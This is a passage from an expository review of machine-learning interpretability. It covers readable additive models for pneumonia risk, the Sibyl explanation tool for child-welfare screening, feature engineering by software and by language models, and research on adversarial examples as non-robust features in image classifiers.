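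Caruana and colleagues also trained an extended version, GA2M, which adds terms for pairs of features. The program fits the single curves first, then ranks all 1,035 pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. It kept ten pairs, and a doctor can view each as a heat map, so the whole model consists of 56 pictures and a constant.

The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. The model's constant is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. If a patient's other terms add up to zero, the predicted risk is about 8% for a 40-year-old (1 / (1 + e^2.47)) and about 14% for an 86-year-old (1 / (1 + e^1.85)).

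The asthma term has only two values, one for patients without asthma and one for patients with it. GA2M learned the old pattern again, so the value for patients with asthma was below zero. An expert can set the term to zero, so that asthma no longer counts, or move that value above zero, so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the model's predictions up or down overall.

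Deleting the asthma term from the trained model is safer than removing the asthma feature and retraining. Caruana and colleagues point out that when a feature is missing during training, the curves of related features change. The curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease could then include part of the asthma effect, which would be harder to spot there.

The readable models did not lose accuracy here. The table gives AUCs for pneumonia and for a larger task, predicting which patients will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many decision trees. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

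| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

This comparison doesn't include the 1990s network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it at about 0.86, the same as GA2M. Only 451 of the test patients died, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

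Medical experts in the original study had divided each continuous feature into ranges, such as ages 18–39 and 40–54. When Caruana and colleagues trained GA2M on those ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The logistic regression in the table used the ranges, which is probably part of the reason it scored lower.

The readmission model was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each, and has more than 4,000 terms. No one will study them all, so Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much each contributes to one patient's score. This lets a doctor follow an individual prediction, but a rule like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed if it matters for only a few patients.

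### How much did reading the model help?

Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule learner had found the asthma rule, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". That is likely, but they report no test of it. An easy test would have been to switch asthma from "no" to "yes" for the test patients and check whether the network's predicted risk fell.

The same trick works for every feature. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, use a standard version, the partial dependence profile. It sets one feature to the same value for every patient, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. Forty-six such profiles would have given the team a rough picture of the network. But an average can hide a rule that applies only to some patients, such as a rule that asthma lowers risk for young men with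 a fever. GA2M cannot contain a rule like that, because none of its terms involves more than two features. This is an advantage over a network, which uses equally readable inputs but combines them in ways people can't read.

People can also see a rule without recognising that it is wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors already knew. In GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appear to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. They say the original study recognised neither problem, although some of its models were readable. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86, but the curve alone cannot show why. The first might reflect retirement or a change of health insurance. The second might reflect how doctors treat the very old, or it might be an accident of the training data.

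An odd curve can be useful even to someone who does not know what it should look like. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When the researchers looked into it, they found no recorded values in that range, because the database stored both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

Accuracy tests would not have caught the asthma rule. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so the rule also helped predict their deaths, and a corrected model would probably have a slightly lower AUC. In a talk two years after the paper, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and argued that it would still be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. But the data give the expert little help in making the right correction. Only someone who knows about intensive care can tell from hospital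 records that the asthma point is in the wrong place, and the records don't show how far to move it.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Caruana and colleagues present their result as progress on a trade-off between accuracy and readability. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that the two necessarily conflict in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her claim is mainly about tables of meaningful features, such as medical findings. It does not cover raw measurements like those in the Higgs benchmark, where using only the physicists' formulas lowered AUC by 0.08.

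Some of her evidence comes from her team's work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results let the team find and fix errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. She also cites COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about equally well in one Florida county. Readable models also matched the black boxes in a credit-scoring contest.

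Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. A limited amount of data usually allows a large set of models that are almost equally accurate but work differently, which she calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied enough, it probably contains at least one model that people can read, though Rudin admits that this model may be hard to find. Very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on data in tables, and she infers from this that the set is often large.

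The alternative is to keep the black box and explain it with a second, simpler model. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one could replace the original. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, governments forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

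Gosiewska and Biecek also call the superiority of complex models a myth, but their results are mixed. They compared plain logistic regression with tuned boosted trees on 30 datasets. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.97 on Spambase and 0.83 on a diabetes dataset, while the trees had 0.98 and 0.84. On a dataset about electricity, the gap was much larger, with 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.92 for the trees. They then used the trees' partial dependence profiles to divide each feature into ranges, and logistic regression on those ranges reached 0.86. On tic-tac-toe positions, however, the same method lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.74. How much worse a readable model performs evidently depends a great deal on the dataset and on how well someone has prepared the features.

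### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Rudin complains that researchers tend to publish comparisons on datasets that favour their own method. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tried to avoid this by examining 1,053 datasets by hand and keeping 51. Their leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1000. A model rated 400 points above another should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses.

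The leaderboard includes the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a current version of GA2M. In 2025, with tuning and with several versions of each model combined, EBM was rated 1292, and three popular kinds of boosted trees were rated 1446, 1489 and 1532. The best of them should therefore beat EBM on about 80% of datasets. EBM is at a consistent disadvantage, but Elo ratings don't measure how much accuracy it loses, because a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 0.1.

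Boosted trees have since fallen behind tabular foundation models. These models are trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. To make predictions for a new table, a model takes the labelled rows as part of its input and needs no further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its model, without tuning, beat all the tuned and combined competitors. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), by September 2026 the top ten on TabArena were all either foundation models or systems that automatically combine many models. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that the fourth-place model had a rating of 1904 in November. That rating is only roughly comparable with EBM's 1292, because the competitors have changed since EBM was rated.

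The differences look smaller in AUC. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives an average of 0.872 for an earlier foundation model, TabPFN v2, and 0.851 for a random forest. The newer models don't always score higher on medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) gives an AUC of 0.842 for TabPFN-3 and 0.828 for boosted trees on a diabetes dataset. The trees scored higher on two collections of intensive-care records, with 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

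Choosing a readable model in advance is also difficult. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared readable methods, including seven on 79 classification datasets. They found no stable ranking for classification, and a dataset's properties did little to predict which method would do best. An organisation that tries only one readable model may therefore overestimate how much performance it must give up for readability.

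These results support Rudin's main claim, which is only that the trade-off is not inevitable. They give less support to her view that no algorithm clearly dominates on tabular data, which also makes large Rashomon sets plausible. Some methods now win much more often than others, and the additive model is not one of them. The additive model's loss of accuracy may still be too small to matter in a given hospital, as it was for pneumonia.

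Her argument that reading a model improves the data is harder to test with a leaderboard, because the datasets stay fixed. TabArena also splits its data at random, so a pattern like the asthma one would appear in both the training and test rows and raise the score of any model that learned it. A foundation model has no asthma curve for a doctor to inspect or redraw. It would take the same 46 findings as inputs, but *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) says that understanding of how such models turn a table into a prediction is still very limited.

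## Child-welfare screening: engineered features that users could not read

Doctors already knew the features in the pneumonia models, such as age and blood pressure, from their daily work. In child protection, people also wrote the features by hand, but for a computer to process, and some baffled the social workers who had to use the results.

Anyone in the United States who suspects child abuse can report it to a local agency, where screeners decide whether to investigate. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) report that agencies received 4.3 million such referrals in 2018. They investigated 56% of them and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those investigated. A child can die if screeners miss a case, and a needless investigation can do a family lasting harm.

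Some counties therefore give their screeners a computed risk score. Zytek and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing one. The score comes from a linear model with 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and past court cases. The model estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years and converts that estimate to a score from 1 to 20. By the usual standards this model is easy to interpret, since people chose every feature and each has a single weight.

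The researchers first watched three teams of screeners discuss seven to nine past cases each, using only the usual case information and the score. The teams tended to ignore the score when it contradicted their own judgement. One team said they wished they knew "how we got to the score".

### What confused the screeners

The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool that explains the score. Its main screen lists the model's features, which it calls "factors" as the screeners do, with a bar showing how much each one raised or lowered the child's score. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the child's value and the average. Two past referrals can therefore lower a child's score if the average referred child has more.

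Thirteen screeners tried Sibyl on seven case descriptions and completed 73 analyses. They called the list of contributions helpful in 91.8% of these. They called no other screen helpful in more than 20.5%, including one that let them change a factor and see how the score changed. But their comments revealed several problems with the factors.

The simplest problem was that the screen listed too many factors, over 400, and many had a weight of zero or close to it. The wording was also a problem, because Sibyl displayed yes/no factors as statements marked true or false. A screener might read "child has siblings: FALSE" and have to translate it into "the child has no siblings."

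Age caused a subtler problem because the engineers had included it both in years and as a set of yes/no features such as "child is less than 1 year old", a common technique called one-hot encoding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for a baby the under-one feature adds 0.6 to the model's total, age in years subtracts 0.1, and the feature for ages one to three subtracts 0.05 because it is false. The screener sees three lines about the baby's age, one that raises the total and two that lower it. Each line describes the model correctly, but people don't think about a child's age this way.

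The researchers changed all three things. Sibyl now shows ten factors unless the user asks for more. It rewords false statements as true ones, such as "child does not have siblings". It also merges related features and adds their contributions, so the baby in the example would have a single line, "age: under 1", with a contribution of 0.45. Because the model is a sum, merging lines does not change the score. The researchers did not measure how much these changes helped.

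Rewording would not have fixed the factor that most puzzled one screener. Sibyl listed "2 parents have missing date-of-birth" as a strong reason for a lower score, "which I can't imagine is protective", the screener wrote. The statement is clear, and anyone could check it against the file, but it doesn't explain why missing birth dates should matter. The county may lack birth dates for parents it has had little contact with, though the study did not examine this. If so, the feature would show only that the county has little information about the family, and would perhaps be no better a reason to consider a child at lower risk than asthma was for a patient in the pneumonia data.

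### Trust that comes from agreement

After each case, the screeners rated their trust in the score and wrote down what had affected that trust. Zytek and colleagues sorted 41 reasons for trusting the score at least moderately. The most common, given ten times, was that the score agreed with the screener's own intuition. Screeners mentioned particular factors in the list eight times and the number of factors five times. The 12 reasons for distrust included a score that seemed wrong, a key fact that the model did not use, and confusing information.

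A screener who trusts the score only when it confirms a decision already made gains little from it, and can trust it in this way without understanding the model. The opposite danger is relying on the model too much, which appeared in a parallel study of 12 data and social scientists with no screening experience. These participants said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One participant could not follow a case description and decided to "completely defer to the model".

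Neither figure shows whether Sibyl improved decisions. The case descriptions were real, but the factor values were artificial to protect families' privacy, so there were no true outcomes to compare decisions with. The artificial values may also have reduced trust in the model, since one screener complained of discrepancies between the referral and the tool.

### Which features are readable, and for whom

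The following year some of the same researchers drew on this project and four others to describe what makes a feature usable. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that a model is only as interpretable as its features, and that "interpretable" covers several different properties. These are the ones that matter most to people outside machine learning:

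| Property | What it requires | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Words or codes that the user knows | "M_miss_DOB" |
| Human-worded | The phrasing the user would choose | "Child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | A real-world quantity the user can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | A reason to believe that it is related to the outcome | Missing birth dates as a sign of safety |
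| Trackable | A link back to the raw data | A filled-in value that looks like a real measurement |
| Simulatable | Enough detail to recalculate it | "Test grade over time", which could be a trend or a difference |

Any human-worded feature is also readable, and any simulatable feature is also trackable. The list also includes "abstract concepts", which combine several measurements into an idea the user already has. For example, a formula can combine a student's homework attempts and hours of video watched into a measure of "participation" in an online course.

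Developers and theorists mostly want to see features as the model receives them, even if they have been rescaled or split into yes/no columns. People who use the model to make decisions, or who are affected by those decisions, usually need a version closer to their own language. Ethicists may need either, depending on whether they are checking the model's arithmetic or its effects.

Decision makers also differ in the information they need. The screeners needed meaningful, understandable and human-worded features, because they trusted their own procedure and wanted to use the model to find what they had missed. Clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery wanted to see the pulse signal itself, not just its average. Security analysts looking for infected computers found the original network logs more useful than any feature, because they had to investigate the web domains a computer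 had contacted.

The researchers based the list on their experience, not on experiments that vary one property at a time. Such experiments are rare. Of 106 papers that Zytek and colleagues reviewed, 49 claimed to produce interpretable features, but only one measured interpretability by testing users.

Translating features into more readable ones also has risks. Zytek and colleagues imagine a developer who hides a model's use of race inside a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". Every user could read that label, but an auditor who saw only the label would miss the use of race. If developers instead allowed only features that already seem meaningful, the model could never reveal a pattern that experts don't know about.

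### Formulas that software stacks

Engineers wrote the county's features by hand, but software can produce features much faster. *Deep Feature Synthesis* (Kanter and Veeramachaneni, 2015) introduced a popular method for doing this. Kalyan Veeramachaneni, who helped invent it, later worked on both child-welfare papers. The method builds features from a database of linked tables, such as a shop's customers, their visits to its website and the purchases in each visit.

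The method uses two kinds of operation. An aggregation turns many rows into one value, for example by taking the sum, mean or maximum of a customer's purchases. A transformation turns one value into another, such as a date into its month. The software applies the operations to every column where they fit, then applies them again to the results. A feature's depth is the number of operations applied in sequence to produce it.

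Take an invented customer with three visits. In the first she buys items for $20 and $40, in the second one item for $80, and in the third items for $10, $20 and $30. Three features of depth 2 are:

| Feature | Value for each visit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the maximum | 40, 80, 30 | 50 |
| Mean of the sum | 60, 80, 60 | about 67 |
| Sum of the mean | 30, 80, 20 | 130 |

The mean of the sum is what she spends on a typical visit. The mean of the maximum, which takes a little more thought, is the price of the most expensive item in a typical visit. The sum of the mean is harder to make sense of because it is neither the $200 she spent nor the price of a typical item. A customer who made 13 visits and bought one $10 item each time would also score 130, and so would someone who came once and bought a single $130 item.

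The same feature appears in the software's documentation, Alteryx's *Deep Feature Synthesis*. One sample customer has a value of 472.23, which is the number of visits (6) times the average of the visits' mean purchases (78.71). The feature combines how often people come with how expensive their purchases are. It might help prediction, but a shop manager who saw it in an explanation would not know whether a high value meant frequent visits or expensive purchases. The software also calculates the hour of each customer's birthday, which is zero for everybody because a birthday has no time of day.

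Anyone with the database can recalculate all these features exactly, so they are simulatable in the sense of the 2022 list. They are understandable or meaningful only by chance, because the software stacks operations without regard to what the columns mean. People choose the operations but not the individual formulas, so these features fall somewhere between human-defined and learned. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) describes the usual result of such stacking as high performance and poor interpretability.

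### Features proposed by language models

Unlike the stacking software, a language model can use the names of the columns. Given height and weight, it can suggest body mass index instead of the square root of height. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 methods that work this way. In the most common design, a program sends the language model a description of the task and the columns, often with some sample rows. The model proposes a new feature as a formula or a piece of code. The program adds the feature to the table, retrains the classifier, keeps the feature if the error on held-out data falls, and then prompts the model for another.

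Features generated by language models improve accuracy, but unevenly. *CAAFE*, the method that started this line of work, raised the average AUC on 14 datasets from 0.79 to 0.82, according to *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026). *Multi-level Diagnosis and Evaluation for Robust Tabular Feature Engineering* (Lim and Yoon, 2025) found that good features from language models improved predictions from a handful of examples by up to 10.52%, but that the models' reliability varied widely between datasets.

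The program keeps any feature that reduces the error, whether or not people can read it. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* warns that domain experts often find the resulting features hard to interpret or validate. Hao and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for looking only at accuracy. Their own evaluation also measures how much computation each method uses and how reliably it runs, but neither measure shows whether people can read the features.

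Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, aim for readability from the start. Their language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes ten yes/no features in plain English, then reads each example and marks which features are present. A linear classifier learns a weight for each one. The program reports the classifier's mistakes and the least useful features back to the language model, which writes replacements, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives accuracy on three tasks, in per cent:

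| Task | Word counts | First ten features | Revised features | Language model classifies directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotion (7 classes) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Readable features lowered the score by 8.4 points on news, where the topic names already give a language model most of the information it needs. They raised it by 18.3 points on credit risk, where the language model, when asked directly, labelled 77–85% of borrowers as risky and did no better than chance. Each test used only 100 examples, so the smaller differences mean little. For the credit test, the researchers turned numbers from credit reports into text, but they did not make the obvious comparison with a linear classifier that uses the numbers themselves.

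Some of these features are easier to understand than others. One credit feature records whether the borrower has at least one account that was insolvent for over 60 days, which a person can check in the report. One emotion feature is described as "concrete threat or aggressive action framing". A language model assigns that feature's value, and a reader who understands the description may judge the same text differently. Nobody tested whether people using the description would sort the texts as the model does.

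### Data scientists choosing between human and AI features

Even specialists are wary of features that they can't explain. In *Towards Feature Engineering with Human and AI's Knowledge*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave 14 data science practitioners a table of 99 features for predicting how many Olympic medals a country would win. People had published ten of the features in a data science competition. Deep Feature Synthesis generated the other 89, so the "AI" in this study was stacking software, not a language model. Each feature had a formula, a short description, and an icon showing whether a human or AI had created it. Participants chose the features they thought were best, and could train a model on any selection to see how well it performed.

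Of the 14 participants, 13 chose a mixture of human and AI features, and one chose only AI features. Four chose features based on who had created them, because they trusted human features more. Seven used the icon to decide what to test, and three ignored it. On seven-point scales, participants rated the human features as easier to explain, more trustworthy and, by a smaller margin, better at predicting. Ten had trouble with the explanations of the AI features. Some could not understand AI features that had performed well, so they discarded them.

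One participant chose all the human features, expecting them to perform better "as I know why they were generated". That is a reason for trust, but nobody checked whether the expectation was correct. Zhu and colleagues asked how explainable the features seemed but did not test whether participants could calculate one or predict its effect. They also did not swap any icons, so the ratings may partly reflect a preference for human work. The AI features also outnumbered the human ones and were more complicated. Some caution was justified in any case, because several participants had to defend their models to managers or customers, and a feature they could not explain would have made that harder.

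### Right answers without reasons

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) measured trust and understanding separately in a larger experiment, reported in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. They trained linear classifiers to tell five-star Amazon reviews from one-star reviews by the words they contain. Some of the most useful words predict the opposite of what readers would expect. "Problems" is a sign of a good review, because happy customers write "no more problems", and "fit" is a sign of a bad one, because people mostly mention fit when a product doesn't fit. These words are easy to read, and they also work on new reviews, so they are not accidents of the training data.

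Qu and colleagues recruited 300 people online and divided them into six groups of 50. For each of four such words, every participant said whether it was a sign of a positive or negative review, described situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes.

One group had no help. They got the direction right 50% of the time, and both the direction and the last question right 25% of the time, exactly as if they had guessed. The other groups had one or two aids: a pie chart showing how many reviews with the word were positive and negative, 25 reviews of each kind, or a list of typical phrases from each kind. For the three groups that had the pie chart, the table shows which results were significantly better than with no help:

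| Aid | Correct direction | Valid situations | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Yes | No | No |
| Pie chart and reviews | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart and phrases | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pie chart nearly reveals the direction, so correct answers from people who saw it are weak evidence of understanding. People who saw only the chart were no better at describing when a reviewer would use the word, and they did not trust the system more. Adding whole reviews to the chart raised trust but did not significantly improve the descriptions. Only the chart with typical phrases improved answers about direction, descriptions and trust. People who saw reviews without the chart described more valid situations but did not get the direction right more often. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects.

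Qu and colleagues warn that people shown only the numbers may accept a feature without understanding why it works. The screener who questioned the missing birth dates did not accept the number, but Sibyl had no equivalent of the phrases. One of its screens, much like the pie chart, showed how factor values were distributed among past cases with the same score, but screeners seldom found it helpful.

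The phrases explain why the word is useful in the training data, but this doesn't fully explain the classifier. A classifier that counts single words treats "problems" as a sign of a positive review in both "no more problems" and "problems with the zipper". Someone who has seen both phrases could work out which reviews the classifier is likely to get wrong, but the experiment did not ask anyone to predict its output for a whole review.

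## Photographs altered imperceptibly: predictive patterns people cannot see

Image classifiers also use patterns that people cannot see, even when they compare the original photograph with an altered copy side by side. A screener, by contrast, can see that birth dates are missing, though she may not know why that matters.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly to make a classifier get them wrong, first led researchers to notice predictive patterns that people can't see. A network that recognised a dog in a photograph can confidently label it a frog after a change too small for a person to notice. Most researchers treated such errors as flaws in the networks, caused for example by too little training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the change alters features that really do predict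 the class, but that people can't perceive.

### Useful features and robust features

Take a classifier with two classes, and let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for frogs. A feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

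Here E means the average over all the images that the classifier might encounter. A feature is robustly useful if this is still true after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

The rules usually limit δ to changes that people can barely see, if at all. Suppose ear shape and a faint pixel pattern both have a usefulness of 0.8. If an attacker can lower y · f(x) by at most 0.3 for ear shape, its usefulness remains at least 0.5, so it is a robust feature. If the attacker can lower y · f(x) by 1.5 for the pixel pattern, its usefulness drops to −0.7 and it points to the wrong class, so it is a useful but non-robust feature.

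A pattern spread over many pixels can predict the class well and still be easy to reverse. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose that each value varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 1, but is on average 0.05 above normal in dogs and 0.05 below normal in frogs. A single value is almost useless for telling the two apart. The average of all 3,072 has a standard deviation of only 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so whether it is above or below normal predicts the right class about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who lowers every value by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation, moves the average for a typical dog from 0.05 above normal to 0.05 below, which is typical of a frog.

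*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a similar construction, which adds up many weak patterns, for real photographs of trucks and frogs. Goh also points out a flaw in the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. A mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one meets the definition, although nothing about the mixture is mysterious.

### Training on labels that look wrong

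To show that networks really use invisible patterns, Ilyas and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network on the CIFAR-10 training photographs.
2. Choose a target class for each of these photographs, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one on the list, so that all dogs become frogs.
3. Change the photograph in 100 small steps, each of which makes the network more confident that it belongs to the target class. The limit on the total change is so strict that, spread evenly, it would move each brightness value by less than 1% of its range.
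4. Label the altered photograph with its target class. To a person, it is an ordinary picture of a dog with the label "frog".
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs only.
6. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

A person who learned from the fixed-rule labels would call every dog a frog and get every test photograph wrong. The networks did much better. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary photographs, including a repeat of the experiment with nine groups of animals from ImageNet:

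| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog's ears and snout, which can't teach a network to recognise frogs, so the network must have learned to recognise them from the tiny changes. Since it then recognised frogs in unaltered photographs, ordinary photographs of frogs must contain the same patterns.

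The fixed rule is the stricter test because the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that relied on them would label ordinary dogs as frogs. The new network made this kind of error on only 16.2% of the test photographs and labeled 43.7% correctly. This version also rules out Goh's mixed features as an explanation. With those features, the tiny change would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, so the new network would learn nothing that helps with ordinary photographs.

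Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether the patterns were specific to the CIFAR-10 test set. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of similar photographs that other researchers collected later, the networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with the fixed rule.

### What robust features alone can do

Adversarial training is the usual way to make a network ignore non-robust features. At each step, the program alters the training photographs to increase the network's error as much as possible within the same strict limit, then trains the network on the altered photographs with their correct labels. Relying on a non-robust feature no longer reduces the network's error, because the alteration reverses that feature.

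Ilyas and colleagues used such a network to build a training set that contained mainly robust features. To make a "dog" for this set, they took another photograph at random, say of a ship, and changed it until the adversarially trained network's embedding was nearly the same as for a real dog. The features that this network uses then matched the label "dog", while anything else in the image came from the ship. As a control, they built another training set in the same way from an ordinary network's embeddings. In the table, the attacks are half as large as the changes in the relabelling experiment:

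| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% |
| Ordinary, on the robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.68% | 0.82% |

Without non-robust features, the network's accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points lower, so it made 9 to 15 errors per 100 photographs instead of 5. The true loss is probably closer to 4 points, because accuracy with the control set also fell by almost 8 points just from the way the images were made.

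Images in the robust set look roughly like the class on their label, while images in the control set mostly still look like the photograph they started from. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) started from random noise instead. The robust features produced images with recognisable edges and sensible colours, while the non-robust features produced what looked like more noise. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also describes robust features as closer to human ideas of meaning.

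But these are impressions of whole images, each of which combines all of a network's features. Ilyas and colleagues did not ask people to recognise or name any individual robust feature. A robust feature can also be a shortcut that fails in unusual cases. For example, planes usually appear against a blue background, and no tiny change to the pixels can remove it, but a classifier that relied on the background would fail on a plane in a hangar.

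### Leaks, distillation and bugs

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment on these results and published six comments with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that every attempt to replicate the experiments succeeded, including those by two initially sceptical researchers. The disagreement was over how to interpret the results.

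One worry was that the altered photographs also contained faint traces of visible features. If every image labelled "frog" had been made slightly greener, a network might learn to associate green with frogs. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten robust features of the altered photographs. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets, so part of the 63.3% may well come from such traces. With the fixed rule it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the fixed-rule version, as Ilyas and colleagues had argued.

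Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the photographs are unaltered. He trained a network briefly, until it was right about 63% of the time, and collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs, labelled with the first network's wrong answers, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network had learned. He also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 91% accuracy by using pictures of clothes that another network had labelled as digits.

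Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that distillation of this kind supports their view, because a first network with useless features would have nothing useful to pass on. That seems right about whether the features are useful, but it doesn't show that people can't see them. In their own example of what Wallace's network might have learned, a green background suggests a frog, and anyone can see a green background. The evidence that the patterns are invisible is the tiny size of the changes, together with the fixed rule that makes visible features point to the wrong answer.

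Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that do not involve useful features. His program looked for changes that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same task. Standard attacks on one network also fooled a newly trained one 82.5% of the time, but his did so 1.7% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule, a network trained on his examples had 2.8% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 33.2% for one trained on standard attacks. His changes had exploited quirks of one network, so training on them did not help another network classify ordinary photographs.

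Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the bugs in a network won't make it immune. Nakkiran's result fits this, but his replication weakens another of their claims, that networks rely more on the invisible patterns than on the visible ones. He allowed larger changes to the images than they did, and with one of his two limits on the size of a change, the new network followed the visible features more often (40.4%) than the invisible ones (23.7%). Which features a network follows more often evidently depends on the details of the attack.

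Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each successful attack on a network, they checked how strongly four copies of that network, trained from different random starting weights, reacted to the altered photograph. When the attack could change each brightness value by at most 1/255 of its range, 64.3% of the successful examples hardly affected the copies, so they were probably bugs. That share fell to 39.6% at a limit of 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest attacks therefore mostly exploit accidents of a single network, while somewhat larger ones change patterns that several networks have learned.

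### Useful for what?

Li and colleagues tested whether the patterns are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They built robust and non-robust training sets and trained networks on them without labels, by matching two versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's embeddings and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method was 0.791 with robust features and 0.307 with non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, had found the two kinds almost equally useful for learning with labels.

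Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work with only one training method, rather than "real" features. They mostly used patterns taken from networks trained with labels, which could have biased the comparison. But patterns from networks trained without labels didn't carry over to other training methods either.

Li and colleagues count a feature as truly useful only if it works for every training method, so whether their result makes the patterns unreal is partly a matter of definition. The result is a good reason to doubt that the patterns reflect anything deep about dogs and frogs. But they still matter to an auditor if the classifier was trained with labels and relies on them, because they affect its decisions whatever another method would have learned.

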